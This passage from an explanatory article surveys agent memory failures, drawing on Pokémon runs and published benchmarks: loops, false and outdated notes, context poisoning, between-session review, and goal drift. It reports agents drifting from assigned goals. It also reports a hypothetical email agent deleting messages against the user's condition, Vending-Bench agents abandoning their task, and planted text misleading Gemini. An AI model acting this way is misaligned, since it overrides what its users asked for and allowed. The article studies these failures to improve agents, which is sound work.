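| Self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Blocking exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Training with a penalty for each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% |
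| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| DeLoop with examples from other kinds of task | 10.1% | 30.3% |

The blocker refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result. This avoids running the call again, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. Detectors that look for exact repeats can also miss slower loops. The coding harness OpenHands flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, but this rule would not catch an agent walking around a gym.

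DeLoop trains the model on its own loops before deployment. It pairs each looping action with the first different, non-looping action that followed, and trains the model to prefer the latter. The number of steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7. The small model solved hardly any more tasks, though, which suggests that it often looped because it could not find a better action. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks solved rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

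Looping is strongly linked to failure in better models too. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of its looping runs and 12 percent of the others. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so removing the loops would not eliminate the whole difference.

### Forced variation

Another approach is to disrupt the agent's usual behavior. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated puzzle box with four moving parts, each of which could block others. They randomly reversed some of the outcomes the model saw, so a part that had moved might appear not to have. With accurate information, the model solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials. With 40 percent of outcomes reversed, it solved the puzzle in about 66 percent and was less likely to repeat the same sequence of moves. Reversing more outcomes than that lowered the success rate again.

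The result shows that the loops did more harm than false information. Supplying false outcomes still isn't sensible for an agent that keeps notes, because the agent would write them down. A harness could instead require an action that the agent hasn't tried, although this also has a drawback. Later Claude models escape from loops faster, but Opus 4.7 sometimes left puzzles that it could have solved and had to travel back to them.

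### Reminders at the moment of need

The most direct attempt to repair all three links comes from Meta, in *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). The paper calls it "behavioral state decay" when information stops influencing an agent's decisions, even though it may still be in the context window. Its system adds a second agent that manages the memory and decides when to interrupt.

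At each step, the memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own store of notes. The store contains stable facts, a record of what the main agent has tried and the results, and an account of progress that the main agent never sees. The memory agent first updates the store. It then either writes nothing or writes a short reminder, which the harness adds only to the main agent's next prompt.

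Wu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The memory agent was always Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Main agent | Alone | With reminders | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
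| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, whereas the reminder system prompted it to rely on the records. In a programming task, the memory agent tracked repeated failures to edit a file and later supplied a workaround.

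Sonnet 4.5 gained more than Opus 4.6, perhaps because a stronger model was advising it. When Opus 4.6 advised a copy of itself, the gains were small enough that chance could account for much of them.

It is also unclear how much the timing of the reminders matters. In another comparison on τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5, the full system solved 61.2 percent of tasks. Showing the main agent the whole store at every step gave 58.6 percent, so selecting what to show seems to help. But a reminder at every step gave 61.5 percent, and advice from a model with no store gave 60.8 percent, each a difference of one task from the full system. The full system did have the highest average when the three businesses were weighted equally, and the airline agent did worse with advice from a model with no store than with no help.

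The reminders require an extra call to a large model at every step. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, lowered the main agent's performance when it gave the reminders without training, and improved it only after training. Even Opus 4.6 sometimes stated a guess too confidently or raised needless concerns. In Silph Co., a memory agent might have counted the visits to each floor and suggested a change of approach, but if its store also contained the claim that items on the ground were worthless, it could have repeated that claim at the wrong moment.

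## False and outdated notes

Better retrieval and well-timed reminders make an agent more likely to act on its notes, which helps only if the notes are true. Notes can be wrong from the start or become outdated when the things they describe change. In a later session, the agent can't easily tell these notes from correct ones, because it has no memory of writing any of them.

### How a false note forms

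Some false notes begin with a misreading of the screen, as when the Pokémon agent mistook a house in Cerulean City for the Pokémon Center. Others begin as guesses. Hershey told Engadget that Sonnet 3.7 would still take a guess as true for hours and make bad decisions in the meantime, while earlier models would do so more or less forever. The agent may at first treat a location as a guess, but if it records only "the exit is in the east", it can't tell from the note in the next session that the location was never checked.

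A true statement can also become misleading when it loses a qualification. In *Pokémon Red*, the roads on both sides of the Mt. Moon cave are called Route 4, but only the one on the far side leads directly to Cerulean City. According to a viewer, Sonnet 3.7 knew that Route 4 led to Cerulean City and concluded that it could get there without crossing the cave, so it kept losing battles on purpose to return to the near side. The words "beyond the cave" would have prevented this mistake, but they are easy to drop from a summary.

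A correct note can become outdated. For example, a shop's agent may record that a supplier charges $2.00 for a can of soda. If the price rises to $2.60 and the note isn't updated, the agent may go on selling the cans for $2.50, at a loss. Outsiders can also plant misleading text in material that an agent reads, as *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed with Google's Gemini assistant.

### How errors add up

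A large collection of notes probably contains some errors, even if the error rate is low. If each note independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a collection of 200 will contain two false notes on average, and the chance that all 200 are correct is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. These errors may do little damage, because a task that depends on only five of the notes has a 95 percent chance of using only correct ones.

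The errors become more serious when the agent writes new notes based on old ones, because the collection could become mostly wrong even if the agent rarely makes a new mistake. Suppose each new note relies on three earlier notes and is false if any of them is false, and the agent makes a new mistake 1 percent of the time. If the notes share no sources and nobody corrects them, the share of false notes rises from 1 percent to 4 percent in the next round, then to 12 and 33 percent. Real agents should do better, because they sometimes check a note against the world and sometimes reach a correct conclusion from a false premise.

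### Lost around Mt. Moon and Cerulean City

One viewer of the first public run of Claude Plays Pokémon (the second if a test run is counted) recalled that the agent's notes had filled almost entirely with falsehoods about how far it had got and how it could get further. The agent became fixated on searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. The stream's administrator remarked that some runs were just cursed and let viewers vote on whether to reset the game, and the run ended.

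Engadget reports that one of the more promising runs, probably the same one, ended because the agent didn't realize it had to talk to Bill, a character who lives north of the city. As long as the agent followed its notes to the southern wall, it was unlikely to find the evidence that would have proved them wrong.

A false belief can also lead an agent to delete correct notes. In the next run, the agent lost a battle on purpose in Mt. Moon and woke up at a nearby Pokémon Center. It wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon. This would have been reasonable if the agent had been right, but it had to explore the cave again without those notes.

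In a later experiment by Anthropic, Claude had trouble in the same area because it had recorded the wrong location for the Pokémon Center near Mt. Moon. It used the Center as a landmark, so it misjudged its own position and kept turning back. 杨 describes it repeating the same mistakes until a review between sessions corrected the note.

### Context poisoning

Google's *Gemini 2.5* paper uses the term "context poisoning" for a severe form of this problem, in which misinformation about the state of the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The agent can then fixate on impossible or irrelevant goals, and undoing the damage can take a very long time.

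In Joel Zhang's harness, a false claim could persist in several places. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept three main goals, along with plans for exploration, preparation and emergencies. If it removed a mistaken goal but kept the false claim that led to it in a summary, it could later set the same goal again.

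The best-known case is the agent's long search for tea, which it remembered from the game's remakes. Another time, the agent guessed that a guard might move if the agent entered and left a house.

For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and the locations of items. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes. Google adds that it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge, which hurt it in a few critical places.

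### When the facts are reversed

These cases don't show how much the notes contributed to the failures, because the models also saw and planned badly. A controlled test from August 2026 isolates the effect of the notes and appears to be the source of the 0.21 and 0.31 scores that Bronsdon reported. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) set up a series of 160 tasks that each required choosing the right tool, and repeated the series 50 times. Partway through, the right tool stopped working and another one worked instead, without notice. The table gives success rates during this reversal.

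| What the agent does with its notes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 21.0% |
| Replaces a note when it finds something new that works | 21.0% |
| Has no notes | 30.9% |
| Clears its memory after failures | 79.6% |
| Retires notes that new results contradict | 95.0% |

Keeping every note worked well before the reversal but was worse than having no memory during it. Replacing notes didn't help, because the agent kept the old note until it found another tool that worked, and the note made it less likely to look for one. The agent at the southern wall had a similar problem. The system that retired contradicted notes made most of its mistakes in the first few attempts after the reversal, before it had seen enough failures to retire the old notes.

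Simple fixed programs, rather than a language model, chose the tools in this test, so the scores describe an agent that follows its notes mechanically. A real model might notice a few failures in its context window and try something else. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that had been updated. It got 58.3 percent right when the memory kept every version and 89.0 percent when it kept only the newest. Keeping outdated notes therefore lowers accuracy for language models too, but this test had no comparison without memory, so it doesn't show that outdated notes were worse than none.

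Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when keeping everything does more harm than good:

*ξη* > *b*

Here *ξ* is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, *η* is the chance that it then follows the note, and *b* is the benefit of the notes that are still correct.

*StaleBench* (2026) tested similarity search on real facts that had changed over time, such as dated facts in the database Wikidata. The search returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give, because both versions name the same person or thing and match the question equally well.

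In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, one of which contained the current answer. When the other three were unrelated, the models were always right. When one of those three was replaced with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In every new error that the researchers classified, the model gave the outdated answer.

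Multiplying the two factors gives a loss of about 29 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 6 for Qwen3-14B. This estimate is rough because the tests used different facts, and Poikarayil and colleagues always showed the models the current answer as well. Still, it suggests that the harm depends heavily on how well the model chooses between two conflicting notes.

Agents often fail to use current information even when they have retrieved it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent had the latest value among its retrieved notes in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30. Improving retrieval barely changed this. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can influence an answer even when the agent has recognized the newer one.

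### Mistakes that produce new notes

Deleting a false note may not remove its error if the agent has already acted on the note. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this in AgentDriver, which plans a self-driving car's path and stores its plans as examples. Its plans always differ somewhat from the ideal path. When it retrieves a flawed plan as an example, the flaw affects the new plan, which it may also store.

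*More Memory, Worse Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, calls a related process "error reproduction". An agent writes a rule, follows it, and stores a record of what it did. When it later draws new lessons from that record, the old rule can reappear among them, even if someone has since deleted it.

Fable 5's Magikarp rule, to add pauses after more than three failed balls, shows how this could happen. A ball will eventually work with or without pauses, so an agent that follows the rule will record many catches that came after pauses. If the agent reads those records in a later session without the rule, it might well write the rule again, with more apparent evidence than before.

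Wang and colleagues tested whether it is safer not to store such lessons. They compared two versions of an agent that could write advice for the current task from records of earlier tasks. One version discarded the advice after the task, and the other kept it for later tasks. Discarding it gave better results in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on household tasks was 54.7 percent without stored advice and 26.7 percent with it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a better model, the difference was much smaller (96.0 and 92.7 percent).

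The stored advice may have done worse because it was written for other tasks, so these results don't prove that errors were reproducing. Wang and colleagues also traced stored lessons back to the earlier lessons they came from. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve some lessons and their descendants mainly in difficult tasks, so both could be flagged even if the advice is sound.

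In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of the same skills, which Qwen3-Coder-Next then used on 30 tasks. It solved 40 percent with the correct skills, 23 percent with none and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. The last two figures differ by only one task. The incorrect skills hurt performance here mainly because the model missed the benefit of correct ones, which helped it solve five more tasks than it did with no skills.

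### Collapse through rewriting

An agent can also make its notes worse while trying to improve them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, studied a method in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it reached without any notes.

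One rewrite removed more than 99 percent of the text of the notes and turned a gain of 3.0 points over using no notes into a loss of 6.6. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". Because the shortened notes were worse than none, missing detail may not have been the only problem. A short general instruction could lead the model to skip checks it would otherwise have made. However, this is a single case, and some of the difference could be chance.

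Repeated rewriting can also make notes vaguer without such a sudden drop. The paper cites work on prompts for generating software tests, in which successive revisions kept producing nearly the same instruction, to create tests that make sure the code behaves as expected. Every test has that purpose, so the instruction gives no useful guidance.

Zhang and colleagues instead store notes as separate entries and change only the ones that need it. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. A model proposes new entries, but ordinary code merges them into the collection, so no single model call can erase everything else. The full system scored 10.6 percent higher on agent tasks than the methods it was compared with, though it also differed from them in other ways.

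### Comparing the defences

Developers have several ways to limit the damage from false notes, and each addresses a different weakness.

| Defence | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Checking a note against the original record | A recent note can be false, and an old one true |
| Confidence labels | Treating a guess with more caution than a tested rule | The model that made the mistake may also set the label |
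| A separate file for guesses | Keeping untested claims out of most sessions | Somebody or something has to test them |
| Retiring replaced facts | Removing the old answer from retrieval | The system has to notice that two notes conflict |

If every note lists the notes and records it relies on, a later session can trace an error and find the other notes that depend on it. Dates alone are of limited help. In the test with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, favoring recent notes scored 51.0 percent, below the 58.3 percent for a memory that kept everything without this preference. It also didn't help when the tools were reversed.

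Confidence labels work better as counts of evidence than as words like "probably", because later results can update a count. Zhou and colleagues estimate the chance that a note is still valid as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), where *s* is the number of results that support it and *f* the number that contradict it. They retire a note when the estimate falls below 0.3. A note with ten supporting results would need 25 contradicting ones before the estimate fell that low, so their system also considers the most recent results alone, which lets it react much sooner. Counts can still mislead, because every catch that followed a pause would count as support for the Magikarp rule, whether or not the pause helped.

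*RIZZ* (2026) comes close to keeping guesses in a separate file. It keeps local rules for each kind of task apart from a shared collection, and adds a rule to the shared collection only once several kinds of task provide evidence for it. One version of *TEPA* tests each candidate note before activating it. By default, it runs three trials to check that the note helps where it should, does no harm where it shouldn't apply, and doesn't affect unrelated tasks. In a test with changing user preferences, adding this check to a memory that simply replaced old notes raised success from 68.6 to 86.3 percent. While preferences were reversed, however, that memory was still 24 points behind the system that also retired old notes.

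Such trials require that the agent can test a claim safely and quickly. An agent can try a door in a game within seconds, but a shop's agent can't quickly test whether a supplier is reliable. Having another model read each note before the agent stores it is easier but less dependable. When GPT-5.5 screened new skills for Wang and colleagues, success on online shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the approved skills to the version that normally discarded its advice lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

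Retiring facts that have been replaced has the best test results, but mostly in tests where the conflict is easy to detect. In a database, each fact has a fixed place, so a new price overwrites the old one. *MoM* (2026) points out that an agent has to work out from ordinary language which fact a note is about, and that the model doing this makes mistakes. For example, "The cans cost $2.00" and "our soda supplier raised prices by 30 percent" conflict but share no key words.

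A system can delete the old version or keep it in an archive that is excluded from ordinary searches. An archive is safer when the replacement turns out to be wrong, and it would have preserved the notes on Mt. Moon. But it has to stay out of the model's normal view, because one of the two models in *StaleBench* did worse when it received both versions than it did with the uncorrected search.

When software can record a fact directly, the model doesn't have to write it down. Zhang's harness built its map of explored squares from the game's memory, so the Gemini agent couldn't misread a wall and save the mistake there. Context poisoning affected the agent's goals and summaries, which lacked this protection.

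## Reviewing and repairing notes between sessions

An agent that stops to check old notes during a task delays the work. Offline review moves this checking to the time between sessions. A model compares the notes with the record of what the agent saw and did, corrects the errors it finds and reorganizes the rest. The agent benefits only if it reads the revised notes in a later session.

Anthropic released its version, called "dreaming", in May 2026 as a research preview for developers who run agents on its servers. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both followed the lead of Nous Research's Hermes Agent. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

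The name refers to human sleep. During sleep or quiet rest, the hippocampus, a brain region that captures recent experience, replays some of it, and the neocortex gradually absorbs it as lasting knowledge. 박정환 points out in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that the comparison helps explain the design but isn't evidence that agents remember the way brains do.

### From transcripts to better notes

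A review starts with the agent's notes and the transcripts of its recent sessions. The transcripts are often too long for one model to read at once. A2X's notes on an Anthropic workshop describe a design that gives each session's transcript to a separate sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job.

The model then checks each claim in the notes against the transcripts. For example, a model reviewing the notes kept by Claudius, the shop agent, could have searched for its supposed meeting with security staff, found no trace of it and removed the note. The model can mark other claims as untested if the transcripts contain no evidence either way. In Anthropic's database test, Opus 4.7 marked which of its facts it had checked, so a reviewing model could start with the unchecked ones.

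When the model corrects a claim, it also has to correct any notes based on that claim. It merges duplicates, removes outdated entries and adds facts that the agent saw but never wrote down. It also links related notes so that the agent can get from one to the next in a later session.

Finally, the model moves the most useful items into the short text that the harness loads at the start of each session, and less important details out of it. Lorica describes an agent framework in which this selection often failed. The framework stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries, before it had seen the task. The right rule appeared on 40 of the 154 occasions (26 percent) when one was available.

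According to A2X, Anthropic's system writes the revised notes to a new store and leaves the original intact. Developers can have the changes take effect automatically or inspect them first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

A review can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single session. Compaction works within one conversation, whereas dreaming can cover many sessions and several agents (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 coding sessions on one software project and found 68 facts that agents had rediscovered on different tasks. Agents had learned one build requirement separately in 59 of the sessions. In one example, an agent's tests failed because they couldn't import a package that was present but missing its compiled output, which would look like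 a one-off problem to an agent in any one session.

Many memory systems update their notes only during a session or right after it, so they can't use evidence from other sessions, according to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). An earlier system, LightMem, adds a periodic offline pass that follows a fixed prompt and considers one entry at a time. In *Auto-Dreamer*, the reviewing model instead learns how to consolidate notes and works from the whole collection and the original records.

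### Sleep-time compute

The idea of using an agent's idle time this way predates dreaming. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model analyze a document or problem before anyone asked about it. The model predicted what users might ask, worked out useful intermediate results and stored them. The researchers came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Letta, the company behind the memory system of that name.

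On reasoning benchmarks, the method needed about a fifth as much computation at the time of the question to reach the same accuracy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The preparation also costs something, so the overall saving depends on how many questions share it. If preparation costs *P*, an answer costs *Q* without it and *q* with it, and there are *n* questions, preparation saves money when

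*P* < *n*(*Q* − *q*)

Suppose *Q* is 10, *q* is 2 and *P* is 20. The total for one question is then 22 instead of 10, but the total for ten questions is 40 instead of 100. This is a 2.5-fold saving, which is also the average that Lin and colleagues measured when several related questions shared a context. They found that the method worked best when the questions were easy to predict. For example, an agent stuck outside a cave will almost certainly need the route through it, but it is much harder to predict what a shop's next customer will ask for.

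Sleep-time compute prepares answers from material the model already has. Dreaming applies the same idea to an agent's memory and also checks whether the stored material is true.

### One wrong building at Mt. Moon

Anthropic's clearest example of such a check comes from *Pokémon Red*, where Claude kept going the wrong way because of a false note about the Pokémon Center near Mt. Moon. 机器之心 reports that the cave's entrance is in the west and its exit is in the east, and that a player who drops off the one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the cave and can't climb up again.

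Claude used the Center as a landmark but had recorded it as east of the mountain, when it is on the western side. When Claude left the Center, it therefore concluded that it had already passed Mt. Moon and marked the mountain as done in its notes. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west. That explanation was consistent with the false note, so the fall gave Claude no reason to doubt the note.

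Anthropic then ran a review of the folder. Claude compared the notes with the session record, found the mistake and rewrote them. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

With the original notes, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop rather than keep looping, but an automatic reply told it to go on. It retreated to Pewter City to heal and buy supplies, and the run ended before it reached Cerulean City.

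This is one illustrative case. Even if Claude had a 50% chance of reaching Cerulean City with either set of notes, a single pair of runs would produce this result a quarter of the time. Claude's reasoning is stronger evidence than the outcome, because it shows Claude using the false location to decide where it was.

The case also suited the method because Anthropic chose a folder with a known error that could be resolved from the session record. The experiment doesn't show how often a review would find an error that nobody had pointed out, or how many correct notes it would damage.

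### A wiki for 350,000 files

A larger experiment tested whether reviews could organize information too large for any context window. Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files, totaling 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running Opus 5 built a wiki about the material. In each session, they explored files, wrote or corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Each session continued from the one before, and the agents coordinated their work through a shared log.

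Claude then answered 25 questions about the documents, and Anthropic measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| The wiki alone, after 2 to 128 sessions | 13% to 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and the wiki, as the wiki grew | 54% to 61% |

Between 2 and 128 sessions, the wiki improved greatly but slowly, gaining about 6 percentage points on average each time the number of sessions doubled. Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than a search tool that needed no such preparation. This isn't surprising, since a wiki leaves out most of what it summarizes. If each session read 200,000 tokens of new material, 128 sessions would cover only 6 percent of the files.

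The wiki was most useful as a guide for the search. Using the wiki and search together raised the score by 8 points over search alone and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. There were so few questions that, if they all counted equally, 8 points is equivalent to meeting all the criteria for two of them.

The wiki would take a long time to save as many tokens as the review sessions used. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, Claude would have to answer 6,400 questions to save 128 million. A company might still find the wiki worthwhile for the better answers, or because employees ask thousands of questions a month.

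The experiment measured how well Claude could map documents, most of which it presumably didn't help write. The notes an agent writes over months of work could be harder to organize, because more of them might be guesses.

### Wikis for legal work

In Anthropic's legal tests, the benefit of a wiki depended heavily on the task. The tests used Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and a set of files on mergers and acquisitions. On one test of 24 questions, Claude scored 87 percent when it consulted a wiki and 73 percent when it only searched. More than half of the questions required information from several files, and many called for judgment or arithmetic.

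In another task, writing a legal memo, Claude could often find what it needed in a single file, and the wiki did not clearly help. A search can find one clause quickly. A wiki helps more when the task depends on noticing that a clause in one contract affects a payment in another, because the reviewing model may already have linked them.

A third task turned ten documents totaling 115 KB into a 68-page wiki of 203 KB, 1.77 times the size of its sources. 机器之心 compares it to Jorge Luis Borges's map that is as large as the empire it depicts. The originals would have taken up roughly 28,000 tokens, so Claude could have read all ten in a 200,000-token window and used less space than the wiki needed.

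One wiki failed in a simulated company acquisition, where Claude had to describe the terms of a set of contracts. The instructions for building the wiki didn't explain what it was for. Several agents overwrote each other's entries in a shared table of contract terms, and the table also summarized some terms badly and left others out. A memo based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts on the grading list, or 72 percent.

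Anthropic then had Claude repeatedly examine the failures, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. Claude found that the contract terms mattered most. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, written by only one agent, that quoted the terms word for word. According to 杨, coverage rose to 100 percent.

Separate pages removed the conflict, much as separate task files had let Carlini's 16 agents work on one compiler. The exact quotations may have helped just as much, since a summary can drop a condition that changes what a term means. Anthropic made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. Claude had also revised the instructions in response to its failures on this task, so a new set of contracts would better test whether they work in general.

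### Where a review falls short

A review can be no more reliable than the record it uses. The Pokémon agent mistook a house for the Pokémon Center. A transcript that kept only the agent's descriptions of the screen would have contained the same mistake, so a review based on it would have confirmed the incorrect note. Catching the mistake would have required the screenshot or the coordinates from the game's memory.

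Even a perfect record contains only what the agent encountered. If the agent stuck in Cerulean City had never gone north to meet Bill, its transcripts could not have shown what Bill would do. But a reviewer could still have noticed that dozens of searches along the southern wall had found nothing, and recommended looking elsewhere.

In Silph Co., by contrast, the record did contain the Card Key, so a reviewer might have noticed that the agent kept seeing it but never picked it up. But if the same model reviewed the record, it might dismiss the key again.

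Facts can also change without the agent seeing it. Two weeks after Bronsdon gave an agent a persistent memory, the agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier. If that approval happened outside the agent's sessions, reviewing the transcripts would not have revealed that the note was out of date. The agent would have had to ask the vendor or Bronsdon.

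Reviews can also introduce errors. Dolezal's company, Dosu, had saved an earlier set of findings from coding sessions as pages of documentation. The pages linked failures to their fixes, but some contained incorrect file paths, and one claim had a citation that didn't support it. A citation can make a false note more dangerous, because an agent in a later session has more reason to trust it.

Suppose a review corrects 80 percent of the false notes in a collection but introduces errors into 2 percent of the true ones. A collection of 200 notes with 10 false ones would have about 6 false notes after one review. Further reviews would bring the number down to about 5 and no lower, because each review would then add as many errors as it removed. A collection of the same size that started with only 2 false notes would have more than 4 after one review.

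Keeping the original store limits this damage, since a developer can compare the two versions and restore what was lost. Reviewing only notes that have changed or caused problems would also expose fewer correct notes to a mistaken edit. These precautions matter most for text that every session loads and for memories that several agents share, where one agent's mistaken lesson could mislead all of them.

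Cost is another reason to be selective. 杨 reports that Anthropic can't keep rechecking every memory and doesn't expect memory to replace searching the original sessions.

### Company figures and a fairer test

The largest reported gain from dreaming comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers and uses Anthropic's service. Anthropic reports that Harvey's agents remembered workarounds for file types and patterns in using particular tools, and that their completion rates rose about sixfold. The figure comes from Harvey's own tests, with no description of the tasks or the number of runs. The agents must have completed at most about one task in six before, since a completion rate can't exceed 100%. The result therefore suggests that dreaming removed some common obstacles in work that mostly failed, but it is weak evidence about agents that already do well.

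The Mt. Moon, wiki and legal results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and Dosu sells a product for storing what coding agents learn, so none of these is an independent test of dreaming. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with changing tools support one part of the process, because agents did far better when they retired notes that new results contradicted. But their system did this as it worked, without a separate review between sessions.

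Lorica's comparison with a copy whose memory is wiped would show only whether notes help. To measure the effect of reviews, the comparison would need a third copy that keeps its notes but never reviews them. That copy should also get as much extra computation as the reviews use, because an agent might do just as well by spending longer on the task.

If reviews raised the chance of reaching Cerulean City from 50 to 80 percent, such a test would need about 40 runs with reviews and 40 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could reduce the cost by starting each run from the same saved game near Mt. Moon. They would also need folders with a realistic mixture of true and false notes, including some folders with no errors, to see how often a review makes good notes worse.

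## Losing sight of the goal

An agent can work towards the wrong goal even if all its notes are true. Gradual departure from the assigned goal, which researchers call "goal drift", is one of several ways agents lose their goals. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing without approval.

| Failure | What the agent might do | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
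| Forgetting the goal | Read the emails, then ask what to do next | A summary records the reading but leaves out the request |
| Replacing it with a subgoal | Perfect a system of labels and never suggest a deletion | An inherited plan lists the labels but not their purpose |
| Dropping a condition | Delete the emails itself | A summary shortens the request to "delete spam" |
| Abandoning it for another task | Investigate a login error all day | Error messages fill the recent context |

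False notes can also set an impossible goal, and in Vending-Bench some agents gave up selling to pursue imaginary crimes.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Over 30 steps it received prices, money to invest, and news and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no order to switch. The researchers compared the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks with that in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent counted as a drift of 0.2.

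All four 2024 models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent first had to pursue a subgoal. In this version, the agent sought profit for up to 64 steps so that it could cut emissions later, and then had to notice when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest ones it kept a few it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

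Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by replacing parts of the agent's history. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of repeated text of the same length, the agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. This evidence is limited because an agent that copies random text can't trade, and the test counts that as drift too.

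### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test and measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*B*

Here *S* is the money in stocks that suit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that don't, and *B* is the total budget. An agent with 80 percent of its budget in suitable stocks and 20 percent in unsuitable ones scores 0.2, and one that invests nothing scores 0.5. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models' scores stayed at or very near zero.

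The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. In a separate test, they let each model seek profit for 15 steps and then changed its instructions to give it the opposite goal.

| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After its own goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |
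| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Recognized the goal but often recovered only partly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Recognized the goal but often recovered only partly | Usually switched |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Recovered fully | Switched |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept its old goal. In a longer takeover that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, much as the 2024 models had.

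A project that switches models partway through, or gives some of the work to a cheaper one, could have the same problem. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the first takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run. In a second simulation, agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room. Most models recovered fully after taking over, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift.

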